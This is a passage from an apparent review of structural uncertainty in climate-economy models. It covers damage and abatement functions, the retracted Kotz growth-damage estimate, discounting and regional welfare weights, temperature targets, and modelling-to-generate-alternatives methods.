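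This is an interaction between structural switches, like the one between A and B in the two-switch example. An analyst who adds only uncertainty to a DICE-like model will conclude that uncertainty makes no difference. Perrissin Fabert and colleagues suggest that modellers may have kept the quadratic form for so long because every refinement they tried on it seemed to add nothing.

Inertia had almost no effect on the SCC, but it delayed abatement. In the reference structure, a quarter of worldviews called for cuts of nearly 20% or more in 2020, and with inertia that figure fell to 10%. The team summarizes the quadratic model as insensitive to inertia, a description that fits the SCC better than the near-term cuts. With a sigmoid and a known threshold, inertia instead raised the median cut in 2050, because a planner who foresees a steep rise in abatement has to begin early to avoid the penalty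 for speed.

The inertia results are also the least reliable, because the team found no sensible criterion for matching the models with and without inertia. Matching the total cost of abatement would not work because inertia adds to that cost, so equal totals would require smaller emissions cuts in the model with inertia. Matching the cost of staying within a carbon budget would avoid this problem but is harder to compute. The inertia runs therefore combine the effect of changing the shape of the abatement cost equation with the effect of higher costs.

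The team concedes that the damage criterion and the choice to adjust the threshold instead of the size of the jump are also "somehow arbitrary". The criterion equalises damage only up to 2100, but the planner in RESPONSE optimises to 2200. If warming continues after 2100, the quadratic keeps rising steeply while the sigmoid is past its jump and nearly flat. Some of the gap in the SCC may therefore come from unequal damage in the 22nd century. A second set of runs with total damage matched up to 2200 would show how much.

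Later models treat the threshold as a random event. Cai describes DSICE, a stochastic extension of DICE in which the climate may tip irreversibly into a worse state. The probability of tipping in a given period is

p = 1 − exp(−λ · max(0, T − T₀))

where T₀ is the temperature below which tipping cannot happen and λ sets how quickly the danger grows above it. Before the event, the SCC is well above its value in DICE, because each tonne avoided makes tipping less likely. Once the event happens, the SCC falls at once, even though most of the damage is still to come, since there is no longer anything to prevent. With five tipping points that influence one another, the initial SCC rises nearly eightfold, and crossing one of them can push the SCC up instead of down if it makes the others more likely. So the precaution that Perrissin Fabert and colleagues found is not peculiar to the sigmoid formula.

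### Damage to output and damage to growth

All the functions so far reduce the *level* of output in the year of the warming. If the temperature fell back, output would largely recover. Some economists argue that warming reduces *growth*, for example because rebuilding a bridge destroyed by a flood uses money that would have built a second one. Each year's loss then carries over into all later years.

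Suppose that warming increases once and stays at its new level, reducing economic output by 0.5% in the first year. The table shows the loss, relative to a world without the extra warming, under three assumptions about later years.

| Years after the warming | Level damage | Growth damage for ten years | Permanent growth damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
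| 40 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 80 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 33% |

The last column is calculated by multiplying output by 0.995 once a year for 80 years. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year to 4.9 times its present size grows to only 3.3 times. People would still be much richer than today, but the loss is 66 times as large as with level damage, even though the first-year loss is the same. DICE is close to the first column. Lower output in DICE also reduces investment, which eventually raises a 0.5% loss to about 0.7% if people save a constant share of output.

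Researchers cannot distinguish the three columns using one year of data, because all three start at the same value. They have to check whether output catches up in the years after a hot spell, when wars, booms and policy changes also affect output.

### What a literature of structural changes adds up to

*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates of the SCC from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. For emissions around 2020, the median estimate was $39 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but a few very high estimates raised the mean to $132. The odds of including damage to economic growth or other lasting damage were about eight times as high for estimates in the top tenth as for the rest.

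The team tracked nine structural changes relative to a model like DICE-2016 and isolated the effect of each by using studies that report results with and without it. A better representation of the Earth system, tipping points in damage, lasting damage to the economy, and limits on how far goods can replace nature each raised the SCC by about 50%. Giving more weight to losses among the poor more than doubled the SCC on average, although that is a change in the objective function. Letting the planner learn about the climate over time tended to lower the SCC.

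Moore and colleagues then divided up the variance that their covariates explained, using the logarithm of the SCC:

| Source of variation | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Choice of model, and allowance for model uncertainty | 24% |
| Growth damage | 13% |
| Earth system | 7% |
| Parameters of the damage function | 6% |
| Limits on replacing nature with goods | 5% |

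Growth damage thus explains about twice as much of the variance as the damage function's parameters, which researchers have studied for decades. But these shares, like Sobol indices, depend on what researchers chose to vary. Only about 2% of the published estimates included climate tipping points, so tipping points explain almost none of the variance, regardless of how much they matter in reality.

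Comparing a study's results with and without a feature also does not meet the equivalence criterion. It holds the rest of the model fixed but lets total damage rise, so the 50% for lasting damage reflects both the timing and the size of the damage. This is arguably the better comparison here, because people who believe in growth damage think the total is larger, and forcing the totals to match would remove the claim in dispute. The equivalence criterion suits questions about the shape of a curve, while the simpler comparison measures how much an estimate would change if a modeller added a missing feature.

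The team also surveyed the researchers behind these estimates, and 68 of 176 responded. More than four fifths thought that SCC estimates in the literature are too low. Those who answered in full gave an average best estimate of $142, compared with the $60 they believed was typical of published work. For each of the nine changes, the team converted the answers into a probability that a good model should include it. These probabilities ranged from 58% to 69%, while no change appeared in more than 23% of the literature.

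Moore and colleagues reweighted the published estimates using these probabilities and the lower discount rates that economists recommend. They did this with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The resulting SCC has a median of $185, a mean of $283 and a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. Within the same forest, including all nine changes instead of none raises the median from $124 to $245.

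That doubling is smaller than the separate effects would suggest. Four increases of 50% alone would multiply the SCC by five if they compounded. Few published models combine several changes, and the forest can only average over combinations that exist, so it cannot show what a model with all nine would produce. Applying the estimated effect of each change directly instead gives a mean of $633. Both figures come from the same studies and survey, and they differ largely because of how the changes are assumed to combine. Cai reports that in DSICE, long-run risk to economic growth and the risk of tipping each raise the SCC, but together they raise it no further than one of them alone, so multiplying their separate effects would be wrong in that model.

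### The retracted Kotz estimate

Financial supervisors began using growth damage from research in 2024. In April of that year, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated that climate change could reduce average income by 19% by 2049, as Scimex reported in *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*. In their damage function, which resembles the middle column of the growth table, a climate shock depresses growth for up to ten years.

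The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, adopted the function that November for the climate scenarios it offers to banks. According to NGFS (2024), the projected loss of world output in 2050 rose from 2–5% to 7–15%, depending on the scenario. The new function also included rainfall and temperature variability, but the network attributed most of the increase to persistence.

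In this revision, NGFS changed the equation and also replaced its earlier pessimistic settings for damage and temperature with median ones. The median settings should have lowered the losses, so the new equation alone probably raised them by more than the published increase. NGFS separated the two effects well by plotting all four combinations of old and new equation with old and new settings, which is a small factorial design.

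The authors retracted the paper behind this estimate on 3 December 2025, after two critiques appeared in *Nature* that August. According to the summary in NGFS (2025), the results were sensitive to removing a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors, and the paper may have understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. The authors told Retraction Watch that they "broadly agree with the issues raised" and had corrected the data and the method, but *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) adds that they will submit a new version, and that their revised analysis still finds damage by mid-century larger than the cost of cutting emissions.

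The retraction affects every model result that uses the function. NGFS (2025) lists the runs of the process-based model REMIND-MAgPIE with integrated damage, all results for physical or combined risk from the macroeconomic model NiGEM, and the regional estimates of lost output derived from the function. The retraction does not affect the short-term scenarios, the separate estimates for extreme weather, or results that cover only the transition to clean energy. The network planned to use a new method in the scenarios due at the end of 2026.

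The synthesis by Moore and colleagues does not depend on the retracted paper, which came out after the studies they collected. The retraction leaves open whether warming damages growth, since the critics challenged the data and the margins of error, but it undermines the most prominent estimates of how large such damage is. Removing one country at a time from the data is an easy sensitivity test, and here it would have exposed a weakness that varying the finished damage function could not reveal.

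### An economy that can collapse

In a model like DICE, even growth damage only makes the economy smaller than it would have been and cannot set off a depression. The modelled economy has full employment and no bankruptcies, and its productivity rises along a path that the modeller supplies.

The model that Bolker and colleagues tested drops this assumption. Its economy follows the work of Steve Keen, an economist who studies debt crises. There is no planner and no objective function. Firms invest more when profits are high and borrow if their profits do not cover the investment. Wages rise faster when few people are unemployed, and prices follow labour costs:

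inflation = η(mω − 1)

Here ω is the share of output that goes to wages, m is the markup that firms charge over labour costs, and η is the speed at which they adjust prices. Employment, wages and debt evolve together and may settle at a healthy equilibrium or at one where employment falls to zero, in some cases while debt grows without limit.

The markup, which has no counterpart in DICE, mattered most. The economy reached the healthy equilibrium from many starting points with a markup of 1.875, from fewer with 1.3, and from none with 1.18. Falling prices may explain this, because they increase the real burden of existing debt. If wages take 60% of output and η is 0.4, as in these runs, the price equation gives inflation of 5% a year with a markup of 1.875, but prices fall by about 12% a year with a markup of 1.18. All three markups lie within or near the range economists have estimated from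 data, so the evidence does not rule out either outcome in this model.

Such a model also needs different sensitivity measures. In DICE, a small change in a parameter changes the path slightly, but here it can move the economy to a different equilibrium, and an average over healthy and collapsed economies describes neither. Bolker and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 sets of parameters and first estimated how each parameter affects the chance that employment in 2100 exceeds 40%. Then, among the runs above 40%, they measured how strongly each parameter was correlated with the employment rate, controlling for the other parameters.

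Without feedback from the climate, the markup had the largest effect on which outcome occurred. When the model included climate damage, a carbon tax and an abatement subsidy, the markup mattered less and climate sensitivity mattered more, so the economic and climate parameters had effects of similar size. When the economy started with low employment and high debt, more parameter combinations led to the healthy equilibrium with the climate included than without it. Bolker and colleagues think that damage and carbon pricing reduce profits, which restrains the investment boom and the resulting debt. In DICE, damage can only make the economy poorer, so varying DICE's parameters would not have suggested this effect.

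In the full model, median warming in 2100 was 3.6 °C, and only 0.5% of runs kept both warming below 2 °C and debt below 2.7 times yearly output. An earlier study of a closely related model had put median warming at 2.4 °C and the share of such runs at 21.5%. Bolker and colleagues attribute the gap to their steeper damage curve, which removes 10% of output at 4 °C of warming, compared with less than 4% in the earlier study. This explanation is doubtful because steeper damage would normally shrink the economy and its emissions, and so reduce warming, unless it also prevented many runs from collapsing. The two studies also drew different sets of parameters at random. Rerunning the new model with only the damage curve changed back would show how much of the gap the curve explains.

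## Changing what the model maximises

An analyst can leave the equations for damage and abatement cost unchanged and instead change W, the quantity the planner maximises. In DICE, W is the sum of the utility people get from consumption. The analyst can vary how much later utility counts, how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and how much each region or person counts. In a process-based model, the form of the climate target has a similar influence.

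### The Ramsey formula

W is a sum of utility, while damage and abatement costs are in dollars. The Ramsey formula, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, gives the discount rate on dollars that W implies:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the *pure rate of time preference*, the yearly rate at which the planner discounts utility just because it comes later. The variable g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (φ in DICE) is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. The planner therefore discounts both out of impatience and because it expects later people to be richer.

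Two sets of values have dominated the debate. Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a ρ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%. In the same period, Nordhaus used a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%. The table shows the results of applying both sets to $1,000 of damage in 100 years, and of changing Stern's values one at a time.

| Values | ρ | η | g | r | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
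| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's ρ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.70 |

ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although people often describe the dispute as one about impatience. The rest comes from η and g, which interact because the formula multiplies them. If the separate effects of the three changes compounded without this interaction, the damage would be worth about $9 today, nearly twice the actual figure.

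The growth rate is a prediction, while ρ and η can be value judgements. Someone who shares Stern's ethics but expects growth of 2% should value the damage at half of Stern's figure. DICE calculates growth within the model, and because growth slows over the century, the discount rate falls too, from 4.5% in 2020 to 3.4% in 2100 in Barrage and Nordhaus's working paper.

### Discounting in DICE

The published version of DICE-2023 reaches a similar starting rate by another route. Barrage and Nordhaus replace ρ with a rate that changes over time:

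ρ*(t) = ρ − ½η²σ²t + βπ

The middle term reflects uncertainty about long-run growth, with σ set at one percentage point a year. People in a slow-growing future would be poorer, so damage to them counts for more, and averaging over possible futures lowers the discount rate for distant dates. With an η of 1, the reduction is half a percentage point after 100 years.

The last term is a risk premium. The *climate beta*, β, measures how far the returns on abatement rise and fall with the economy, and π is the 5% a year that investors earn for bearing the economy's risk. Barrage and Nordhaus set β at 0.5, which adds 2.5 percentage points to a risk-free return of 2% and gives a near-term rate of 4.5%. They concede that the evidence for β is thin. If β were zero, the near-term rate would be 2%, and DICE gives an SCC of $176 with a constant rate of 2%, compared with $50 in the standard optimum. Uncertainty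 about β can therefore affect the SCC as much as a disagreement about ethics.

Different models can agree closely at the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports a mean SCC of $185 from the GIVE model at a near-term rate of 2%, close to the $176 from DICE. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since GIVE's 5–95% range is $44 to $413. But lowering the rate from 3% to 2% within DICE doubles the SCC, and limiting warming to 2 °C passes DICE's cost-benefit test at 2% but not at the standard rate.

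Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, tested a much wider range of views. They ran DICE once for each of 173 surveyed experts, using the values of ρ and η that the expert had recommended. They also updated the 2016 version of the model in steps, with a new carbon cycle and temperature model, damage at 3 °C raised from 2.1% to 6.7% of output, lower emissions of other greenhouse gases, earlier carbon removal, and limits on the speed of emission cuts.

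They summarised the experts' views in two ways. The "median expert path" is the middle result of the 173 runs at each date. The "median expert view" is a single run that uses the middle value of each parameter, 0.5% for ρ and 1 for η.

| | Nordhaus's discounting | Median path | Median view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100, original DICE | 3.5 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.4 °C |
| With new climate and damage equations | 2.2 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.7 °C |
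| With all updates | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.4 °C |
| SCC in 2020, all updates | $82 | $101 | $208 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions reach zero | 2090 | 2080 | 2065 |

The gap between $101 and $208 comes entirely from how the team combined the same answers. The median SCC across the experts' own runs is $101, so the "median view" figure of $208 is well above what the typical expert's recommendation implies. Pairing two middle values may produce a position that few people hold.

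Hänsel and colleagues found that discounting had the largest effect of any update on both the SCC and warming in 2100. But with Nordhaus's discounting unchanged, the other updates together lower optimal warming by 1.5 °C, more than any change of discounting in the table. Adding these updates also reduces the effect of discounting. Moving from Nordhaus's values to the median view lowers warming by 1.1 °C in the original model but by 0.6 °C in the updated one, probably because higher damage already justifies fast emissions cuts for an impatient planner. In the updated model, 76% of the experts' runs stay below 2 °C in 2100, and 32% stay below 1.5 °C.

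### Rich and poor regions

DICE has one representative consumer, so it cannot value a dollar in Africa differently from a dollar in the United States. RICE, its regional version, divides the world into 12 regions. If an extra dollar is worth more to the poor and everyone's utility counts equally, the planner in RICE can raise W by moving income from rich regions to poor ones until consumption per person is equal. Modellers consider transfers on that scale unrealistic.

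RICE avoids them with *Negishi weights*, which the modeller sets in inverse proportion to the worth of an extra dollar in each region:

α = 1/u′(c) = c^η

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. Multiplying it by α gives 1 everywhere, so a dollar counts the same wherever it goes and the planner gains nothing by redistributing. However, this makes richer people's welfare count for more. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) reports that the weight on the United States in 2025 is about 70 times the weight on Africa. With RICE's η of 1.5, that corresponds to consumption about 17 times as high in the United States as in Africa. REMIND, WITCH and MERGE also use such weights.

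Lang compared Negishi weights with *utilitarian* weights, which count everyone's utility equally, and ruled out transfers with an explicit constraint. One utilitarian run had to use a single global carbon price, as the Negishi solution does, while the other could set a different price in each region. Lang repeated all three runs with Nordhaus's and Stern's values of ρ. Prices are in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

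| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one price | Equal weights, regional prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025, ρ = 1.5% | $25 | $29 | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) |
| Cumulative emissions against Negishi, ρ = 1.5% | – | −5% | −21% |
| Peak warming, ρ = 1.5% | 3.00 °C | 2.93 °C | 2.60 °C |
| Carbon price in 2025, ρ = 0.1% | $100 | $121 | $23 (Africa) to a full phase-out in the richest regions |
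| Cumulative emissions against Negishi, ρ = 0.1% | – | −13% | −27% |
| Peak warming, ρ = 0.1% | 1.84 °C | 1.73 °C | 1.59 °C |

The weights alone lower peak warming by about 0.1 °C. Their effect is larger when the planner can charge rich regions more per tonne, so that each tonne costs the same in utility instead of in dollars. Emissions then rise in the three poorest regions, but cuts elsewhere outweigh the increase. Both effects are much smaller than that of ρ, which changes peak warming by more than a degree in every column.

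Equal weights do not always lead to more abatement. In Lang's simple model of two regions, the South has 3.7 times the population of the North and the North is 3.2 times as rich. If η is 1 and an extra tonne costs both regions the same share of income, the weights do not change a uniform carbon price. The utilitarian price is 16% higher if the South loses twice as large a share as the North, and 17% lower if it loses half as large a share. Faster population growth in the South also raises the price, because more people will live there when the damage occurs.

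Each region would prefer a different uniform carbon price. In RICE, the preferred price for 2025 is $64 for Africa, $30 for the United States and $7 for Russia. Lang shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights produce an average of these preferred prices weighted by income, while utilitarian weights produce an average weighted roughly by population.

Africa accounts for almost all of the result in the uniform-price run. When Lang removed Africa from the utilitarian sum, or gave it the damage function of the United States, peak warming returned to 3.00 °C. The effect of the weights therefore depends on one region's damage function. An analyst who varied the weights in a model with equal proportional damage everywhere could easily miss this effect. Lang used only RICE and held saving rates fixed, so the size of the effect could differ in other models.

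### Priority for the worst off

Utilitarians favour the poor only because an extra dollar gives a poor person more utility. *Prioritarians* go further and give extra weight to any gain in utility for someone who is badly off. Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, put this view into RICE with the objective

W = Σ L · [u(c) − u(c₀)]^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

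The sum runs over regions and periods, with no discount factor. The floor c₀ is a subsistence level of consumption, $500 a year in the central case. The parameter γ sets the strength of the priority, and a γ of zero gives ordinary undiscounted utilitarianism. When γ is 1, the central value, a logarithm replaces the power function.

If two people consume $5,000 and $50,000 a year, and η and γ are both 1, an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for the poorer person. Because utility is logarithmic, the poorer person's utility is also half as far above the floor, so the prioritarian planner values the dollar 20 times as much when it goes to them.

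Giving priority to worse-off people can act like a discount rate when later people are richer. If the person on $5,000 has a descendant whose income has grown by 2% a year for a century, the extra weight on the ancestor is equivalent to further discounting of about 0.6% a year. If the descendant is poorer, the descendant gets the extra weight instead, whereas a pure time preference reduces the weight on later people however poor they are.

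Adler and colleagues computed the SCC without climate policy, for values of η and γ from 0 to 3 and of ρ from 0 to 3%. At the central values of ρ (1%) and γ, the prioritarian SCC was higher than the discounted utilitarian one whenever η was at least 0.5, though the ratio approached one as η rose. The example suggests a higher prioritarian SCC too, since priority of 0.6% a year replaces a time preference of 1%. Very low values of η produced SCCs above $10,000 when the planner neither discounted nor gave priority to the worst off, but a γ of 0.3 was enough to prevent this.

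The comparison at central values both removes time preference and adds priority for the worse off. Removing time preference tends to raise the SCC, while adding priority tends to lower it if the people who pay are worse off than those who benefit. The undiscounted utilitarian case, with ρ and γ both at zero, separates the two effects.

When consumption is unequal across regions, the SCC also depends on whose consumption it is measured in. Adler and colleagues express the same harm as an equivalent loss of consumption in the United States, in Africa, or across all regions in proportion to consumption. If η is 1 and Americans consume 17 times as much as Africans, the utilitarian SCC is 17 times as high when measured in American consumption as in African consumption. Two published SCCs can therefore differ greatly even when they describe the same loss of welfare.

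The JUSTICE model allows such comparisons within one framework. According to *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it combines the economy, damage and abatement equations of RICE50+ with FAIR, a simple climate model that the IPCC also uses. Its developers have tested utilitarian, prioritarian, *sufficientarian* and *egalitarian* welfare rules. The sufficientarian rule adds a threshold at an international poverty line of $1.25 a day, and the egalitarian rule includes the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

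In JUSTICE runs from 2026, the prioritarian rule led to deeper emission cuts than the utilitarian one under every Shared Socioeconomic Pathway. JUSTICE can treat welfare and temperature as separate objectives, in which case it produces a set of policies with different trade-offs instead of one best path, and someone has to choose among them. In one set of runs, the analysts kept the top tenth of policies by welfare and picked the one with the best climate result. Choosing differently could change the recommended policy even under the same welfare rule.

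### Climate targets as objectives

Since a process-based model with a fixed target leaves out damage, the wording of the target determines which years of warming matter. A modeller can write a limit of 2 °C in two ways:

T(2100) ≤ 2

T(t) ≤ 2 for every year t

Under the 2100 limit, the world may pass 2 °C in 2060 and cool again by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The model includes no harm from the decades in between. The limit on peak warming forbids this *overshoot*. Barrage and Nordhaus compare a strict temperature limit to a damage function that turns steeply upwards at that point. By the same reasoning, a limit for 2100 alone is equivalent to a function with no damage through 2099 and a prohibitive penalty in 2100. Few people would say this describes what they care about. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues argued in 2019 that targets for 2100 encourage late action, and proposed that modellers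 set peak warming first and treat what follows as a separate choice.

Whether a model can meet a temperature target can also depend on how the target is defined. DICE-2023 cannot realistically keep warming below 1.5 °C throughout, because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. The SCC for 2020 in that run is $3,557. Before they added earlier carbon removal and the speed limits, Hänsel and colleagues found that 1.5 °C in 2100, after some overshoot, was optimal under the median expert view. The two models also differ in other ways, notably that DICE-2023 does not allow net removal of emissions until after 2120, so it has little means of returning from an overshoot this century.

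The discount rate affects when emissions are cut, even when the target is fixed. Under a carbon budget, a tonne emitted today and removed later leaves the total unchanged, so the model compares the cost of avoiding it now with the discounted cost of removing it. If removal will cost $300 a tonne in 50 years, the discounted cost is $26 at a rate of 5% and $111 at 2%. At 5%, the model postpones every cut that costs more than $26 a tonne, and later generations remove the carbon. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues studied this effect in 2019 and recommended lower discount rates than process-based models commonly use.

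In a cost-benefit model, a low discount rate can increase carbon removal, the opposite of its effect under a fixed carbon budget. Hänsel and colleagues allowed net removal from 2050, about a century earlier than the version of DICE they started from. Experts' low discount rates then produced some of the largest removals, up to 18 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100 at the edge of the 95% range. In DICE, a low discount rate favours less warming overall, achieved through both early emission cuts and late removal. Under a fixed budget, it can only change the timing. For the two central expert cases, earlier removal lowered warming in 2100 by less than 0.1 °C but delayed emission cuts, which moved some of the cost to later generations.

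### Observed behaviour or an ethical view

Modellers disagree about whether W should describe how people behave or prescribe how much each person's welfare counts. Barrage and Nordhaus take the descriptive view, comparing themselves in their working paper to a marine biologist who does not judge the eating habits of whales. They fit ρ and η to market returns.

The best argument for this position is that money can earn more in other investments than in abatement. If ordinary investment returns 4.5% a year and abatement returns 2%, a dollar invested grows to $82 in a century, while a dollar spent on abatement grows to $7. Anyone who cares about people in 2120 should then prefer the investment, however low their own ρ. But this works only if somebody makes the investment and passes the proceeds to the people whom warming harms. Otherwise, those people are not compensated for the damage.

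The ethical side points out that interest rates reflect choices by people alive today, mostly about their own money. Richer people have more influence on these rates, and people born in 2090 have none. There is also no single market rate to copy, as Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge, because taxes, borrowing limits and risk make rates differ. An ethical W at least makes the judgement visible, but the answer depends on whose ethics the modeller adopts. Surveys suggest some common ground. *Philosophers reinforce economists' support for climate change mitigation* reports that philosophers as a group support the same discount rate as economists, for different reasons.

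Negishi weights raise the same dispute between regions. Their defenders can say that large transfers do not happen and that the weights reproduce a competitive market without them. Lang objects that, under these weights, a dollar counts for less to a richer person when comparing generations but not when comparing regions. Lang also objects that RICE resets the weights in every period, which distorts the planner's choice between present and future, whereas Takashi Negishi's original theorem uses one constant weight per person. Explicitly banning transfers in the model also rules out unrealistic ones, without weighting anyone's welfare by income.

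The descriptive approach is better for projecting what people will do, and the ethical approach is better for recommending what they should do. Nordhaus himself, in a passage Lang quotes, wrote that the maximisation "has no compelling normative properties" if the distribution of income is ethically unacceptable. A carbon price from a descriptive W therefore needs a separate ethical argument to justify it as the right price.

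A long-run forecast that uses a descriptive W assumes that the behaviour behind recent market rates will continue. Barrage and Nordhaus lowered ρ from 1.5% to 1% in their working paper largely because interest rates had fallen, and the average discount rate to 2100 went from 4.2% to 3.9%. If interest rates changed direction again, a projection that runs for centuries would have to be revised again.

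If W is chosen on ethical grounds, the forecast assumes that the world adopts the modeller's values, and this affects much more than climate policy. In a standard growth model with DICE's γ of 0.3, growth of 2% a year and capital that wears out at 10% a year, people save 23% of output under Nordhaus's older values of ρ and η, and 30% under Stern's. The higher saving rate eventually makes the economy about 11% larger. In DICE-2023, runs with low discount rates have higher emissions in the early years, an odd result that occurs because people save more and output is higher.

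An analyst can separate these effects by holding saving at its observed rate and changing W only for the choice of climate policy, as Lang did with the regional weights. The analyst can then let saving respond too in a second set of runs. If projected output or emissions change only in the second set, the cause is the assumption that households and firms will save at the rate implied by the planner's ethics.

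## Replacing the single best path with near-best and robust paths

A model that reports only its best path leaves out others that are nearly as good. In DICE, for example, the run with a 2 °C limit is worth almost as much as the cost-benefit optimum. Analysts can find such paths by searching for those that cost only slightly more than the best one. They can also test many paths in many possible futures and keep those that perform acceptably in all of them.

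### Searching for near-best paths

Suppose wind power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, solar power costs $51, and the two are otherwise interchangeable. The cheapest system then has no solar power. A system that is half solar costs 1% more, and one that is entirely solar costs 2% more. Modellers call such an optimum *flat*. Since nobody can predict costs in 2050 to within 2%, the all-wind result is poor evidence that the world should build only wind.

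*Modelling to generate alternatives* (MGA) is a family of methods for exploring the region around an optimum. E. Downey Brill and colleagues introduced it for land-use planning in 1982. Price and Keppo (2017), in *Modelling to generate alternatives*, brought it to a large global IAM, TIAM-UCL, which finds the cheapest energy system that meets demand in 16 world regions. Their version has four steps:

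1. Solve the model as usual and record the lowest total cost, C*.
2. Add a constraint that total cost may not exceed (1 + s) · C*, where s is a small *slack*, such as 1%.
3. Drop the cost objective and make the model find the solution that differs most from every solution found so far.
4. Add the new solution to the list and repeat step 3.

They measure the difference between two solutions j and k as

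D(j, k) = Σ |PEᵢ(j) − PEᵢ(k)|

where PEᵢ is the world's total use of energy source i from 2010 to 2050, discounted at the same rate as costs. The sum runs over ten sources, including coal, gas, oil, nuclear and wind. Step 3 maximises the distance from the new solution to its nearest predecessor:

maximise minₖ D(j, k)

For example, suppose the cheapest system uses 60 units of coal and 40 of gas, and the first alternative uses 20 and 80. A system with 25 and 75 is 70 units away from the cheapest one but only 10 from the first alternative, so it scores 10. A system with 40 and 60 is 40 units away from both and scores 40. The rule keeps the search from returning slight variants of solutions already found.

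Price and Keppo generated five alternatives at each slack of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without climate policy, coal use varied by about 50% in either direction at a slack of just 1%, and gas use by about 30%. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 varied by 10 billion tonnes or more either way, mostly because electricity generation switched between coal, gas and renewables. At a slack of 10%, emissions in 2050 could be almost double those of the cheapest path. An emissions forecast based only on the cheapest path therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the world minimises cost exactly.

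Oil use was much more stable. Total use varied by about 10% at the smallest slack, and use in transport varied by at most about 20% even at the largest.

Most energy sources varied less in a second scenario, which required the world to halve its carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 levels by 2050. Without a cap, the model can create a very different system by burning much more coal. The cap excludes many such systems, and any extra emissions from coal require cuts elsewhere, which use up part of the slack. At a slack of 1%, coal use still ranged from about 25% below to 50% above its level in the cheapest solution. But in every solution the power sector cut its emissions by 79–93% from 2005 levels, and did so before transport. Oil use in transport stayed between about 25% below and 10% above its level in the cheapest solution.

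Of the two stable results, early decarbonisation of electricity is the more reliable because it agrees with other models' results. The result for oil is weaker because the search favours the cheapest way to create difference, and replacing oil in vehicles was a more expensive way to do that than switching fuels in power stations. Price and Keppo warn that a slack of 10% might well be enough to transform transport. A direct test would keep the cost limit and minimise oil use in transport. The runs also used pre-2017 assumptions about vehicle costs, and batteries have become much cheaper since.

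### What the distance and the slack leave out

The choice of distance measure affects which alternatives appear. Price and Keppo measured difference in primary energy, so the model sometimes used its slack on inefficient technologies, which raised total energy use and therefore counted as difference. Emissions also varied more at a slack of 5% than at 10% in almost every year. The true range cannot be narrower at 10%, because a larger slack allows every solution that a smaller one does. The five solutions at 10% missed part of that range because the search did not target differences in emissions.

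The alternatives found also depend on the search method. Price and Keppo compared theirs with *hop-skip-jump*, Brill's original method, which penalises energy sources according to how much earlier solutions used them. The first alternative from hop-skip-jump differed clearly from the cheapest system, but the later ones were nearly identical to that first alternative. Price and Keppo suspect that, once almost all ten sources carried a penalty, the model could do little except reduce total energy use.

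A simpler approach minimises and then maximises each quantity of interest within the cost limit. For ten energy sources, this takes 20 runs and gives the full range of each, which five very different solutions cannot guarantee, but it does not show which combinations are possible. For example, a system may be able to do without either onshore or offshore wind, but not without both (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025, *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*).

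Newer methods try to map all the combinations. They rely on *convexity*, a property of linear models that makes any blend of two near-best solutions near-best as well. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) used this property to sample 500,000 alternatives with little computation. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025) say in *ORACLE* that the approach becomes impractical beyond about eight variables. Their method bounds the near-best region with two shapes. The inner shape contains all blends of the solutions found so far, and the outer one contains everything the search has not yet ruled out. The largest gap between them is the most the search could still be missing, so the analyst knows when to stop. On a model of the Swiss energy system, they found that the usual MGA methods left large areas unexplored.

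The choice of slack is partly arbitrary. Lombardi and colleagues report that modellers usually choose between 2% and 20%, with little evidence beyond the British record and a few pilot studies. Allowing some slack is easier to justify than any particular amount, because real energy systems have departed from the cheapest path. Across six studies of European and American energy systems, even a 2% slack allowed wind capacity to change by up to 47%, and solar capacity by up to 68%, of the cheapest system's total renewable capacity.

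Lombardi and colleagues recommend that, before calling a technology indispensable, modellers should at least minimise its use while allowing only a small increase in cost, and see how much remains. This test takes very little computing time. Ideally, they would also have planners and the public help steer a wider search. This may be necessary because, as *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) explains, exploring near-best solutions does not ensure that the alternatives reflect what stakeholders care about.

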